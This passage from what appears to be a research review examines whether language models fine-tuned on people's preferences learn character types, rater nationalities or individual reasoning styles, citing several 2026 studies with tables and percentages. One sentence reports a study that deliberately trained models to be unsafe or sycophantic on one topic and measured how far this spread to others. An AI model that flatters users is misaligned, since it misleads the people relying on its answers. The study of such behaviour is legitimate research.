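The Latin experiment can't show whether the model learned what the helper enjoys or recognized the helper as a lover of languages. People who prefer Latin to botany probably tend to prefer Greek to zoology, so both explanations predict the same answers. A helper who loves Latin because of one poet and finds Greek tedious would distinguish them, but the stories included no such person. The training data also described thousands of helpers with different names and the same taste, so it was about a type of person rather than an individual.

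Other results in *Story Imprinting* do show that character types matter. In one set of stories, helpful characters talk about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. (The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped.) After training, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 percent. When instructed to be dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit. The model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

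In another set, the characters differed only in whether objects such as mugs and sweatshirts linked them to an elite university. The assistant copied the habits of characters linked to the university 50 percent of the time and the habits of the others 22 percent of the time.

But the researchers note that talking about bees after a prohibition isn't typical of any familiar character, so a model can attach a new trait to a type it already knows. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights also support this, since no familiar type of condo buyer has them. Models can evidently learn arbitrary preferences for the kind of case they were trained on, and may rely on familiar types only for other kinds of case.

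How far a trait spreads also depends on the trait and on the training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to be unsafe or sycophantic on one topic, and found that the rate of that behavior on the topic often predicted its rate on others. Many fictional characters share these broad traits, and an editor's particular tastes may not spread as predictably. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned a behavior while playing a character such as a "Playful Mentor". The behavior spread more widely if the researchers had first trained the character to respond like the model's default assistant. A preference learned while playing a named editor might therefore appear only when the developer uses that name.

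Researchers could extend Plunkett and colleagues' method to distinguish between the hypotheses. They could give Macbeth random weights for attributes that condos share with hotels, such as quiet and natural light, train a model on his condo choices, and test it on hotels. If the model applied the same weights to hotels, it couldn't have got them from a type, because they were random.

### Do raters pass on their opinions?

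People from the same country are also a type, at least loosely. If a model can recognize American raters from their taste in chatbot replies, its answers might reflect typical American opinions on subjects the raters never discussed.

A small experiment tested this with raters from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico in the PRISM data. For each country, the researchers trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter model on about 600 preferences. They used only conversations in which raters had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They then gave the models questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in the four countries.

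The models did not reliably move toward their own raters' opinions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the American and British models matched their own country about 0.02 better than the other three, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. All four models were closest to American and British opinion.

This is weak evidence against the transfer of opinions, because the models had hardly learned anything distinctive about their raters. A classifier using 22 features of wording and layout could tell the American model's writing from the British model's only 53 percent of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. A model has to recognize what kind of person its rater is before it can infer that person's other opinions, and a larger model trained on more data might do so.

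### One real person on a new topic

Studies of real individuals have found less transfer than the experiments with invented characters. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small model with 7 billion parameters to build simulations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the real and simulated replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any simulation. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulations.

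Fine-tuning helped mostly with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter. On questions about opinions and preferences, looking up relevant old messages and putting them in the prompt helped more. Combining the two worked best. But looking up messages only retrieves what the volunteer has already said, about films for example. On a subject they had never mentioned, there would be nothing to look up, and the model would have to work out what they would say.

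Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested models directly on new topics. They collected first-author papers by 217 AI researchers and sorted each researcher's papers by topic. The main experiments covered 100 of these researchers. Models had to reason about a problem from a researcher's newest topic as that researcher would. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely the model's reasoning matched the meaning of what the researcher had written.

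| What the model saw | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Someone else's earlier work | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| The person's earlier work | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| The person's work on the new topic | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.72 |
| The person's actual reasoning | 3.63 | 3.83 | 3.86 | 3.99 |

Gu and colleagues stress that the person's own earlier work helped more than someone else's, so the models responded to who the person was. But all four models scored slightly lower with the person's own work than with no information. On separate ratings of habits of thought, such as which trade-offs the person tends to make, the earlier work helped a little or not at all.

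Three doctoral students also read 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts based on earlier work. They judged that 51 percent simply imitated the person's past research, 38 percent tried and failed to capture how the person thinks, and 2 percent succeeded. The rest had nothing to do with the person's thinking.

Training a separate set of weights for each researcher barely changed how well the meaning matched. Training one model on all the researchers brought the wording closer to theirs but made the meaning match less well. Qwen's score for meaning, for example, fell from 3.41 to 2.99. Wu and colleagues found much the same when they trained simulators to imitate people's online comments.

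The task may be nearly impossible in some cases, because a published introduction also reflects coauthors and reviewers, and a researcher may move to a new topic to think differently. Gu and colleagues didn't ask anyone who knew the researchers to attempt the same task, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to a lack of clues in the earlier papers.
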